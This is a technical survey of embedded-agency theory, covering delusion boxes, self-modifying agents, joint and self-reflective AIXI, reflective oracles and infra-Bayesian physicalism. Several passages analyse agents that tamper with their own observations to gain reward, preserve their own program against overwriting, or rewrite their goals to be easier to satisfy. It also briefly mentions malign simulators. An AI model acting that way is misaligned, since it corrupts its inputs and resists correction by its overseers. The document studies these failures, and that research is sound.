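Defining a score for an embedded predictor requires deciding which worlds to test it in, how to score it there, and how much weight to give each world.

Testing the predictor in every computable world would be strange, since almost none of them contain a machine that runs it. One could use only the worlds that do, but nobody has precisely defined what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. Yudkowsky raised much the same question about updateless decision theory. The set of worlds must also include the real one. Soares notes that the Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but physicists once had similar confidence in Newton's laws.

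A predictor that can act may improve its score by changing what it has to predict. A robot could improve its log loss by covering its camera, since darkness is easy to forecast. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave several kinds of agent a "delusion box", a device that can replace an agent's observations with anything the agent chooses. They argued that an agent that values only correct predictions will use the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Soares asks whether building new sensors should raise an agent's score, and whether making the world easier to predict should.

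Soares wants weights that favor simple worlds but warns that simplicity may be hard to define for "possible realities". The critics propose a bridge prior for these weights. It can't be completed without a definition of containment, because its bridges are supposed to end at a physical object that does the reasoning. It also leaves the scoring open, since it doesn't determine whether a robot should get credit for covering its camera.

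An agent raises a further problem if its goals concern the world rather than its inputs. Suppose we want to score a robot by how much diamond it makes, counted as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. We would have to find those atoms inside a Turing machine that computes the world, perhaps with laws of physics that nobody has thought of yet. That requires something like a bridge from the world to a quantity we care about. The reader who suggested the temperature input also proposed defining goals as functions of observations. Soares replied that a function that could work out from camera images how much diamond really exists would already be most of an artificial general intelligence.

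### A predictor that rules out its own existence

Solomonoff induction avoids the question of size because it is larger than any world it considers. *Embedded Agency* treats being larger than the world as a general requirement for Cartesian agents. A predictor inside the world can't meet this requirement, and Soares shows what happens if one simply shrinks Solomonoff induction to fit.

Suppose a predictor considers only programs shorter than l bits that run for at most t steps between observations. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, there are about a million programs, and running them all takes about a billion steps per observation. A world that contains this predictor has to compute it, so a program for that world also needs at least about a billion steps per observation. That is far over the limit of 1,000, so the predictor assigns zero probability to every world that could contain it. Increasing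 t to a billion doesn't help, because the predictor then needs about 10^15 steps per observation.

The predictor can still use rough models that treat its own chip as a black box, which limits the damage from this zero. But it will do badly when the next observation depends on the details of its own computation, for instance if a second robot running the same program stands in front of it.

A bridge prior has the same difficulty. The laws of a world may take few bits to write down, so a robot could store the hypothesis "these laws hold, and I am the machine in the corner". But it can't run those laws forward to get a forecast, since the world they describe includes everything the robot computes and much else. It has to judge the result without doing the computation. Researchers call its uncertainty about the result logical uncertainty, because the result follows from facts the robot already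 has. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this, since it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. In 2015, Soares wrote that no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, including Soares, published logical induction, a computable procedure that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language such as arithmetic and keeps revising these probabilities. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Polynomial time means that the computation the strategy needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The prices must eventually reflect any pattern that such a strategy could find, because otherwise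 a trader could use the pattern to make unlimited profits.

A logical inductor can therefore learn to predict the results of long computations well before it could finish them. For example, if no fast strategy finds a pattern in certain far-off digits of π, it learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10%. It also learns to hold accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. These abilities are a good part of what the robot in the corner needs. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that the inductor's limiting probabilities dominate the universal prior, so in that limit a reasoner loses at most a constant by using them instead of M.

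However, the guarantees concern the long run and do not specify how soon the inductor will get any particular computation right. Wyeth adds that the best current proposals for this kind of uncertainty outperform all polynomial-time methods but take exponential time. Logical induction also does not specify which worlds to consider or how to find the robot in them.

### Agents that choose their next program

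Soares recommended models designed for self-modification, and Ring and Orseau had already built some. In their 2011 model, the agent's program is part of the environment, which can read it and overwrite it. The agent outputs an ordinary action together with a proposal for its next program, and the environment returns an observation o together with the program c that will actually run next. The value of an action a after a history h is

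v(h, a) = Σ_{o,c} ρ(o, c given h and a) · [w · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))],

where ρ is the agent's prior over environments, u(h′) is the utility of the extended history h′, and w is a weight that depends on the time. AIXI's formula has a "max" where this one has c(h′), the action that the next program would really choose. An agent with this formula could consider writing Omega's pattern into its registers, work out that the resulting program will drop the $1 and lift the $100, and count the $100 in its favor. Heating Up remains out of reach, because in this model an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the agent's program.

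The new term also gives the agent a reason to protect its program. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that maximizes reward and has a delusion box, which it can set to show the highest reward at every step. It can keep receiving that reward only while its program survives. If the only alternative is a "simpleton" program that always does the same thing and sets the box to show no reward, the best policy for getting reward is also the best policy for keeping the original program intact. The argument assumes that the agent already knows its environment. An agent that is still learning would face the anvil problem again, because it would need a ρ that predicts damage to the program before any has occurred.

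Sometimes a rational agent should give up its program. In the *Simpleton Gambit*, described on LessWrong, any agent that makes itself unable to act, apart from some default action, is offered an extremely high reward. An agent that maximizes utility accepts if the offer is genuine, but it loses a great deal if it misjudges whether the offer is genuine. An agent might also rewrite its goals so that they are easier to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a change and judges them by its current utility function. Neither condition concerns the simplicity of worlds, though an agent needs good forecasts to meet the first.

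### Choosing the first bits

In their 2012 paper, Orseau and Ring also removed the outside computer. In a space-time embedded agent, the environment runs the agent's program with whatever time and memory it has to offer. In an interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains the idea with a block of memory in some computer or robot, and asks which initial contents of the block would lead to the best future. If m_t stands for the contents at step t, the agent is the string m_1 of at most L bits that maximizes V(m_1), where

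V(m_1…m_{t−1}) = Σ_{m_t} ρ(m_t given m_1…m_{t−1}) · [γ_t · u(m_1…m_t) + V(m_1…m_t)].

Step t has weight γ_t. The formula contains no actions or observations, and the only choice is what the first bits are. After that, ρ describes what the world does with them, and m_t may come to include the entire environment.

Orseau and Ring give an example in a cellular automaton like Cai's world. The agent is a square of cells, some of which form a pattern called its heart, and the utility is 1 at every step as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and if the square has enough cells, it may have to be a clever machine that detects gliders and moves out of their way. The definition still works if the agent drifts off or the boundary between it and its surroundings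 blurs.

Both of Soares's games fit this framework. Register contents are part of the memory block, and heat is another effect of a computation that the world carries out. If the designers know the rules of Precommitment, the best bits are something like Soares's short program. The objection that its designer knew the rules no longer applies, because designers are supposed to put what they know into ρ. If they are unsure which game the robot will face, the best bits presumably form a program that learns. The definition doesn't require this program to reason about itself, but it selects one that does if that leads to higher utility.

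Some critics complained that such a general framework loses the inputs and outputs that are essential to agents. Orseau replied that an artificial intelligence might copy itself and spread over many machines, so that nobody could say where it begins and ends. He told those who found the framework too difficult, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". Wyeth and Hutter grant that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

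MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarizes work by Fallenstein and Soares on a version of the framework in which the agent uses formal logic to decide whether to rewrite itself. The agent has to reason about its later versions, and simple rules for trusting them either let it put off an important task forever, because it can always prove that a later version will do the task, or prevent it from approving even obviously safe rewrites.

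The larger gap in the framework is the distribution ρ. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal prior adjusted for everything the designers know, but admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Soares thinks the framework adds little to our understanding of naturalized induction because it requires the designers to supply a distribution that already expresses their beliefs about the world. The designers could start from Solomonoff's M or from a bridge prior P. If the bridges are unrestricted, the two priors forecast the contents of the memory block about equally well in the long run. But the designers choose the first bits only once, so a difference of a few bits between the priors could lead them to build a different machine.

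## Predicting one's own actions: joint distributions and reflective oracles

AIXI and hardened AIXI both treat the agent's actions as free input that no hypothesis has to explain. The most direct way to put the agent into its world is to treat actions and percepts as a single string, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 …, and use the universal prior M to predict all of it. Wyeth recalls that when he first worked with Hutter, he thought he had "brilliantly solved" the problem this way. He now calls the result "a worse theory of intelligence".

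### One string for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter call an agent that plans with this prior joint AIXI. After an action a_t, it forecasts the next percept with the ratio

M(e_t given a_1 e_1 … a_t) = M(a_1 e_1 … a_t e_t) / M(a_1 e_1 … a_t).

The agent's own actions now count as evidence about the world. Suppose two programs have predicted every percept equally well, but the first gave each of the last 20 actions a probability of 90% and the second gave each 50%. The actions shift the odds by a factor of 1.8^20, or about 127,000, in favor of the first. AIXI's prior would leave the odds unchanged, because its programs don't predict actions.

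Wyeth and Hutter examined the joint prior in an environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives the same digit as its reward. A short program can copy the action, so AIXI's prior loses at most that program's length in bits on any sequence of actions. But Wyeth and Hutter adapted a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint prior's probability for the correct digit falls short of one by at least some fixed amount at infinitely many steps. Its total loss on the percepts therefore grows without limit, so it does not dominate AIXI's prior. They conjecture that AIXI's prior doesn't dominate the joint prior either.

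This is consistent with the bound on log loss, because that bound covers actions and percepts together. For example, a program that flips a fair coin for each action and then copies it as the percept loses n bits over n steps, all of them on the actions. M therefore loses at most n + c bits in total, for some constant c. If M predicts the actions well enough to lose only n − 100 bits on them, the bound allows it to lose 100 + c bits on the percepts. On the bad sequence, M's total loss on the percepts keeps growing, so its loss on the actions must fall further and further below n bits.

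To rule this out, one would compare M with a rival that uses M's forecasts for the actions and the copying rule for the percepts. Both would then predict the actions equally well, so any difference in performance would come from the percepts. But M's forecasts are ratios that no computation can approximate from below, so this rival is not guaranteed to be among the hypotheses M dominates.

Rescaling M so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to one at every step solves part of the problem. Wyeth and Hutter showed that the rescaled joint prior learns every deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, whatever the agent does. For example, M might give the correct digit a probability of 0.8, the wrong digit 0.001, and the data stopping 0.199. Rescaling raises the 0.8 to about 0.999. The original joint prior's long-run error is therefore that it keeps giving too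 much probability to the data stopping, not to the wrong digit. If the data stopping means death, joint AIXI would repeatedly assign a non-negligible probability to its own imminent death in a world that only repeats its input.

The positive result doesn't establish how quickly the rescaled prior learns. It also doesn't cover environments that involve chance, such as one that copies the action 90% of the time. Whether it extends to them is an open problem, though Wyeth and Hutter think it's unlikely to.

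The negative result is limited because it lets an adversary who knows M's forecasts choose the actions. No computable sequence of actions has this effect. In the copying environment, an agent that wants reward should always choose 1, which produces the string 1111…, and M learns that string easily. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI would settle on this policy or that it would ever produce a bad sequence.

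Wyeth and Hutter also mention a different mixture that may be more natural. Its hypotheses still describe both actions and percepts, but their weights depend only on how well they predicted the percepts. This mixture dominates both AIXI's prior and the joint prior, so the negative result doesn't apply to it, even without rescaling. However, its weights don't update on the reasoner's own actions.

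### No grain of truth

Wyeth and Hutter had to assume an adversary because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. AIXI's actions therefore come from a process outside its hypothesis class, and the usual convergence theorems don't apply to them. A reasoner's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the process that generates the data. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this condition in 1993 for players who learn about each other, and it is hard to satisfy.

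Their setting was repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In each round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. MIRI gives an example with two strategies, "always defect" and "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who thinks that the opponent probably always defects, but might play tit for tat, may do best to defect until the opponent cooperates and then switch to tit for tat. An opponent who considers only the original two strategies has no grain of truth about this player. Adding the new strategy to the list changes the opponent's beliefs, so the opponent's best strategy may become another one that isn't on the list.

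A few small classes avoid this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Kalai and Lehrer. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some set time, or forever, and defects permanently once anyone has defected. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. To consider all computable worlds, a reasoner needs a much larger class with this property.

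More computing power alone doesn't let a predictor model itself. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) explain in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that Solomonoff induction must compute the next bit of every hypothesis without getting stuck on one that runs forever. It therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that decides whether a given program ever stops. But a halting oracle covers only ordinary programs, and a predictor that consults the oracle isn't one. A stronger oracle could cover that predictor, but not the still stronger predictors that consult the new oracle.

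### Two robots and two doors

In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced a different device, the reflective oracle. Given a program T, an input x and a number p, the oracle answers yes if T prints 1 on input x with a probability greater than p, and no if the probability is smaller. If the probability equals p, it may answer at random. T may flip coins and consult the oracle, even about T itself.

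Suppose robots A and B each choose door 0 or door 1. A wants to use the same door as B, and B wants to use a different one. If A simulates B to predict its choice, the simulated B simulates A, and so on forever. Even a device that could predict B without this endless simulation couldn't give a definite answer. If B chooses door 1, so does A, but then B should have chosen door 0. Each robot can instead ask a reflective oracle whether the other's chance of choosing door 1 is above one half.

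| B's chance of choosing door 1 | Oracle's answer to A | A's choice | Oracle's answer to B | B's choice | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Yes | Door 1 | Yes | Door 0 | No |
| Below 1/2 | No | Door 0 | No | Door 1 | No |
| Exactly 1/2 | Yes half the time | Door 1 half the time | Yes half the time | Door 1 half the time | Yes |

Only the last row works. The oracle may answer at random only when a robot's chance is exactly one half, and its random answers make each robot's chance exactly one half. Neither robot has to simulate the other.

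Each robot's chance of choosing a door depends on the robots' preferences. Suppose meeting at door 1 is worth 3 to A and meeting at door 0 is worth 1. A prefers door 1 if B's chance of choosing it is above 1/4. The oracle now has to answer yes to B three quarters of the time, which sends B to door 1 exactly a quarter of the time, while A's chance remains one half. These chances form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

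Sometimes several sets of answers are consistent. If both robots want to use the same door, the oracle can send both to door 0, send both to door 1, or give each robot an even chance of either door. Which of these happens depends on the particular oracle, not on the two programs, and the theory assumes that everyone uses the same oracle.

A program can also use the oracle to find another program's probabilities without running it. It queries the oracle at p = 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4, and keeps halving the interval. Twenty queries determine the probability to within one in a million. If the other program sometimes runs forever without printing anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the outputs 0 or 1, so the total is always one. This removes the shortfall that made joint AIXI keep predicting silence. It also means that a hypothesis has to represent death as a percept that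 repeats forever, rather than as the end of the data. This makes no difference to an agent's choices if that percept has a reward of zero.

### A predictor inside its own hypothesis class

Fallenstein and colleagues used such an oracle to define reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. The hypotheses are all programs that may flip coins and consult the oracle, and simpler ones still get more weight. The resulting predictor and an agent that plans with it are also programs that consult the oracle, so both belong to this hypothesis class. The agent can ask the oracle which action has the higher expected reward and accept a random choice if two actions are equally good. In MIRI's words, AIXI can then "meaningfully entertain hypotheses about itself and copies of itself".

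The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to compute one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that at least one is computable in the limit, as M's forecasts are. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no result this good is known for AIXI, which may be harder to compute. So an agent with a larger hypothesis class may be easier to approximate.

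Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also found that, even with a grain of truth, agents that maximize expected reward under their beliefs may explore too little and generally don't converge to a Nash equilibrium in unknown games. Agents do come arbitrarily close to one if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current weight, and acting for a while as if it were true.

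Wyeth and colleagues extended the theory to any finite number of possible actions and percepts and gave fuller proofs. They also showed that ordinary Bayesian players with such beliefs approach an equilibrium in a repeated game if they already know its rules. The players' strategies are also computable in the limit.

With a reflective oracle, the joint prior can also learn the copying rule. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves this with the kind of rival that was missing for M. The rival follows a given rule wherever the rule makes a prediction, and uses the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. Because programs can consult the oracle about the predictor, this rival is now in the class. The actions cost the rival and the predictor the same, so they cancel, which leaves

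Σ_t −log₂ ξ(e_t given a_1 e_1 … a_t) ≤ K(rule) + C,

where ξ is the reflective predictor and C is a constant. An adversary may choose the actions in any way, even with full knowledge of ξ, and the total loss on the percepts still has a limit.

Kusum proves a similar result for rules that involve chance. If K(rule) + C is 50 bits, ξ's probability is off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 1,730 steps on average. The rule may be vague, specifying only, for example, that some event has a probability between 30% and 50%. The forecasts then approach that range. Kusum leaves open whether a similar result holds for the ordinary predictor when the rules involve chance.

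A robot may know a lot about one part of its life and little about the rest, so rules that apply only some of the time are useful. In *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior*, Chiang and Wyeth consider forecasters, called experts, that are "awake" only during certain stretches. One expert might predict events in a shielded corridor and another events in a radioactive room. With an oracle, the predictor's total loss exceeds the sum of the experts' losses on their own stretches by at most about the number of bits needed to describe the experts and the switching times. Each expert may use the entire past, including stretches when it was asleep. Chiang and Wyeth found only a weaker version of this bound for the ordinary prior.

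### Self-reflective AIXI

An agent that can predict its own actions doesn't have to assume that it will carry out its plans. Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023, an agent that keeps one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy. It plans only one step ahead, choosing the action with the highest expected reward if it afterwards acts as it predicts. They assumed that the agent's policy was among its hypotheses but gave no example in which this was true. Reflective oracles provide such an example.

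Wyeth's version, self-reflective AIXI, has a single reflective prior over actions and percepts together. It chooses

a_t = the action a that maximizes E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … given the history and a],

where γ_t is the weight of the reward at step t. Where AIXI's formula has a "max" sign for each later action, the expected value E averages over later actions as well as later percepts, using the probabilities that the agent's beliefs give them.

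In the radiation example, if radiation flips the robot's choices 40% of the time in the hot room, the robot will have bagged waste on about 60% of the days in that room's log. Self-reflective AIXI expects this to continue, so it goes to the cool room. Unlike hardened AIXI, it doesn't need to recompute its past choices.

| Chance that radiation flips a choice | Ordinary AIXI | Hardened AIXI | Self-reflective AIXI |
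|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 in the hot room | 0.8 in the cool room | 0.8 in the cool room |
| 90% | 0.1 in the hot room | 0.9 in the hot room | 0.8 in the cool room |

The second row shows a weakness of self-reflective AIXI, which can't exploit reliable flips as hardened AIXI can. It looks only at the action finally performed, so it selects "bag", notices that it usually spills in the hot room, and avoids the room. Wyeth considers this reasonable, since a decision theory should determine which action we want to take if we have control. He argues that the agent correctly handles interference that gives its choice no effect, or a small chance of changing at random, provided that it has learned to predict the interference.

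Wyeth also found that with a reflective oracle, it hardly matters whether the agent has one joint prior or separate priors for itself and its environment. A program can use the policy prior for actions and the environment prior for percepts, so the joint prior includes their combination and dominates it. Conversely, the joint prior's forecasts of percepts define an environment in the separate environment class, and its forecasts of actions define a policy in the separate policy class, so the combination of the separate priors dominates the joint prior. If the program, the environment and the policy each take at most 200 bits to describe, the total losses on any history differ by at most 400 bits.

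So an agent can learn whether there is a sharp boundary between itself and the world, whether or not it starts out assuming one. The copying environment shows that a comparable equivalence fails for ordinary universal priors.

Wyeth also asks what would happen if the agent read its own source code. It would presumably become almost certain of its next action, and would then have to evaluate alternatives that it considers nearly impossible. The calculation is still defined, because the prior gives every finite history a nonzero probability. But if an agent is 99.9999% sure that it will turn left, its forecast of what would happen if it turned right depends on hypotheses that share the remaining millionth of the weight, and these may be strange. Wyeth regards this as an open problem that nobody has defined precisely.

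### Sink or swim

Uncertainty about one's own behavior can also prevent an agent from acting on a good plan. In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher known as Diffractor, an agent wants to move from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink and drown. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, and does so. A self-predicting agent jumps only if it thinks the chance that it will swim is more than 50%. If its initial estimate is 40%, it stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum.

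Wyeth sees a tradeoff, because an agent built to trust its plans would go back to the hot room. Catt and colleagues had avoided the problem with a technical assumption that, in Wyeth's view, amounts to the agent knowing in advance that it will swim.

Wyeth tried to replace this with a more transparent condition, which is that in a deterministic environment, the agent is nearly certain of the correct environment and of its own rule for choosing actions. He claimed that its policy would then be close to optimal, but he later marked the theorem as broken because the agent may undervalue actions that it doesn't normally take. Sink or swim shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 99.9% to the hypothesis that it follows its own rule, and the rule makes it stay on the island. Jumping contradicts that hypothesis, so to evaluate a jump, the agent has to rely on the other 0.1%,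 which may consist of hypotheses in which it sinks.

Wyeth thinks specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might repair the proof, but he doesn't believe the theorem is true as he stated it. The warning was still there in May 2026, and he didn't announce a repair in the title of any post through August 2026.

Random exploration is another way to avoid the disputed assumption. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, modify Self-AIXI so that it occasionally takes a random action. They prove that its policy eventually comes close to optimal, provided its beliefs contain a grain of truth. How close depends on how often it explores.

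This guarantee is weak for a robot that can die, because it compares the agent's future rewards only with the best rewards still available from its present situation. Once the agent dies, both are zero, so it counts as optimal. If a robot has a 1% chance at every step of dropping the anvil on its own chip, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 1 in 23,000. The theorem is compatible with this, and the same theorem for an agent with a bridge prior would be too.

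Kim and Lee's main result concerns a new agent, AIQI, that has no model of the environment. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction, but sometimes explores. Given a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can again provide, it also becomes nearly optimal in the long run. If an agent with no hypotheses about worlds can achieve this, long-run reward can't be a reason to prefer a prior over simple universes. Unlike AIXI, AIQI can fail to learn a good policy from data that another policy produced.

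### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, develops a theory of self-predicting agents. The agent's hypotheses are about universes, each consisting of an environment together with the agent's own policy. These universes generate actions and percepts directly, so unlike the hypotheses in Bensinger's proposal, they don't need physical laws and a bridge that extracts the agent's data from them.

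Such an agent can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it plays one round of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the agent believes its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability q, cooperating has an expected value of 2q and defecting has an expected value of 3 − 2q, so it cooperates if q is above 3/4. Against an exact copy, q is 1 and cooperating is worth twice as much as defecting. AIXI treats the opponent's current move as independent of its own and defects. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's.

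Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior leads to beliefs of this kind without further assumptions. Describing two unrelated 300-bit policies in a universe takes about 600 bits, while describing one such policy shared by two agents takes 300 bits plus a short instruction to use it twice. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

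This supports part of the argument about linked robots that saw an anvil crush one of them, where AIXI's free actions were an obstacle. In a joint prior, programs must also predict the observer's actions, and a program is shorter if it reuses its description of the other robots to do so. But the theorem shows only that some information is shared, not that the robot would give its own destruction enough weight to leave the anvil alone.

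Meulemans and colleagues construct the Reflective Universal Inductor to obtain a grain of truth. This predictor can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and its hypotheses include all computable universes. They prove that it exists and present it as an alternative to reflective oracles. An agent whose beliefs contain a grain of truth will, with probability one, come to predict the future correctly, even if other agents keep learning and changing.

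Several such agents together approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions that nobody takes, so an agent that stays on its island because it wrongly expects to sink can still be part of such an equilibrium.

### Consequences for a bridge prior

The critics were right that AIXI cannot represent itself, and fixing this takes more than a small change to AIXI. But reflective oracles keep the preference for short programs and enlarge the set of programs. They involve no bridge hypotheses, and a bridge prior over computable universes doesn't solve the problem they solve. Like AIXI, an ideal planner that uses the unrestricted bridge prior P exactly is too hard to compute, so no universe in P's sum can contain it. If the critics then require every bridge to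 end at the physical object that does the reasoning, no bridge can meet the requirement. Supporters of a bridge prior would have to let their universes consult an oracle too, or find a substitute. If they then put no further restrictions on universes and bridges, their prior and the reflective universal prior should again dominate each other.

A bridge prior might still have an advantage in the weight it gives to a first accident before the robot has seen one. The theory of reflective oracles does not ensure that such an accident gets enough weight, and it does not protect against simulators in other universes. It may even help them. One objection to the malign-prior argument was that nobody in a computable universe can compute the universal prior, but in the enlarged class, some universes have inhabitants who can consult the oracle and find out exactly what the predictor will forecast.

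The largest gap is that the theory ignores limits on computing power. A reflective agent can reason about agents as powerful as itself, but it has unlimited time to think, so a faster chip would not help it. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat repeated self-improvement. Any agent in a universe with limited computation is itself limited, so Wyeth warns that a theory of unlimited embedded agents might be a "theory of nothing". One could study real agents as their computing power grows toward the ideal, but the result may depend on whether the agent's power or its environment's grows faster.

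## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: inferring which programs the universe runs

The critics want every bridge to end at the physical object that does the reasoning, but reflective oracles don't help them define that object. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a definition. Roughly, a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. An agent that knows its own source code can then work out, for each universe it considers, whether that universe runs the code and on which inputs. The agent needs no separate bridge hypothesis, because the mathematics already includes the bridge. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is the most developed formal rival to Solomonoff induction for embedded reasoners.

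Kosoy explains one motive in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. A Cartesian reasoner may take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, because "all pixels are black" is a short description of its data and the exception adds few bits. But describing a covered camera in terms of quantum fields takes a great many bits, and a physicist would dismiss the hypothesis at once.

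A defender can answer that Solomonoff induction loses only a bounded number of bits to such hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel reply that a few extra bits can mean a long delay for an agent that learns by trial and error. For example, a password of n binary digits takes n bits to describe, but an agent rewarded only for entering it correctly needs on the order of 2^n attempts to find it, or about a billion for 30 digits.

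### Beliefs without exact probabilities

Kosoy and Appel build on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief that replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. The agent does not consider any distribution in the set more likely than another. Economists call this unquantified uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. The agent judges each option by the distribution under which that option does worst.

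Suppose a robot knows only that the chance that a corridor is blocked is between 10% and 60%. Entering the corridor has a loss of 1 if it is blocked and 0 if it is clear, while a detour always has a loss of 0.5. The corridor's expected loss could be as high as 0.6, so a robot that minimizes its worst-case expected loss takes the detour. A Bayesian robot that settled on the middle of the range, 35%, would take the corridor.

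The main advantage of infra-Bayesianism is that a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy considers data in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple rule and the odd-numbered bits fit none of the agent's hypotheses. Failing to predict the odd bits can prevent a Bayesian agent from learning the rule for the even ones. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis that the even bits follow the rule and the odd bits may be anything. If the true process is one the hypothesis allows, the agent does at least as well on average as in the worst case it planned for.

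### The bridge transform

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs. The physical part is a set of possible histories of the universe, which each hypothesis may describe in its own terms, such as atoms or quantum fields. The other part is a set of possible tables, each listing an output for every program under consideration. Only one table is correct, but the agent can't run every program to find out which. Programs that never finish get an arbitrary entry, which is harmless because no observation can contradict it.

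The two parts are usually connected. If a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation, the agent doesn't know the result or the number that will appear on the screen, but it knows that they will agree. Formally, a hypothesis Θ is a set of probability assignments over pairs (y, x), where y is an output table and x is a physical history. The probabilities in an assignment may add up to less than one, as in a semimeasure. The set contains every weighted average of its members and every assignment obtained by lowering a member's probabilities.

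The bridge transform turns Θ into a belief about triples (y, α, x). The new element α is the set of output tables that the physical facts leave open. If every table in α gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. An assignment θ over triples belongs to the transform, Br(Θ), if it meets two conditions. The table y must always be in α, and θ must pass the following test for every rule s that replaces tables with tables:

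replace each y by s(y), delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and ignore α; the result must belong to Θ.

The test checks whether one can freely change the program outputs that the physical facts leave open without reaching a combination that the hypothesis forbids. Kosoy and Appel admit that this intuition came later and that they justify the transform mostly by its mathematical properties.

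### A universe with one bit

In a simple example, the universe's entire history is one bit x, and there is a single program whose output y is 0 or 1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about y. In the first case, x always equals y, like a screen that displays the program's output.

If the program were not running, the bit would be compatible with both outputs. In the triple with y = 0, α = {0, 1} and x = 0, changing y to 1 gives an output of 1 with a bit of 0. The hypothesis forbids this, so the triple fails the test. If α contains only 0, changing y to 1 leads outside α, so the test discards the changed triple and nothing forbidden remains. Only triples in which the bit determines the output survive, so under this hypothesis the program runs.

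If the bit is 0 whatever the program outputs, changing y never produces a forbidden pair. The triple with α = {0, 1} passes, so the program need not be running.

Noisy connections lie in between. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability of "not running" is 1 − d, where d measures how much the program's output affects the physical probabilities. For one bit, d is the difference between the chance of a 1 when the program outputs 0 and the chance of a 1 when it outputs 1.

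| How the bit depends on the output | Chance of a 1 if the output is 0 | Chance of a 1 if the output is 1 | d | Probability that the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are always equal | 0% | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| They are equal 90% of the time | 10% | 90% | 0.8 | at least 80% |
| They are equal 60% of the time | 40% | 60% | 0.2 | at least 20% |
| The bit is always 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | anything from 0 to 100% |
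| A hidden coin flip decides whether the bit is equal or opposite to the output | 50% | 50% | 0 | anything from 0 to 100% |

In the second row, the universe behaves as if it copied the output 80% of the time and otherwise tossed a fair coin that gives the right bit half the time.

The last row works like an encrypted message, with the coin as the key. Under a more detailed hypothesis, whose histories include both the coin and the bit, the two together determine the output, so the program certainly runs. The transform gives only a lower limit because a more detailed description of the world may always show that more programs run. Kosoy and Appel use a similar case to explain why an agent must apply the transform to each hypothesis before averaging over its prior. "The bit equals the output" and "the bit is the opposite of the output" each imply that the program runs, but an even mixture of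 the two looks like the last row.

### How the agent finds itself

Let G be the agent's own program, which takes a history of actions and observations as input and outputs the next action. G can obtain its own source code through quining, a standard programming technique. The agent can test whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room by comparing two actions G might output on seeing one, such as raising its left hand or its right. If the physical universe would differ between the two cases under that hypothesis, then the universe runs G on the input "red room", and the agent can expect to see one.

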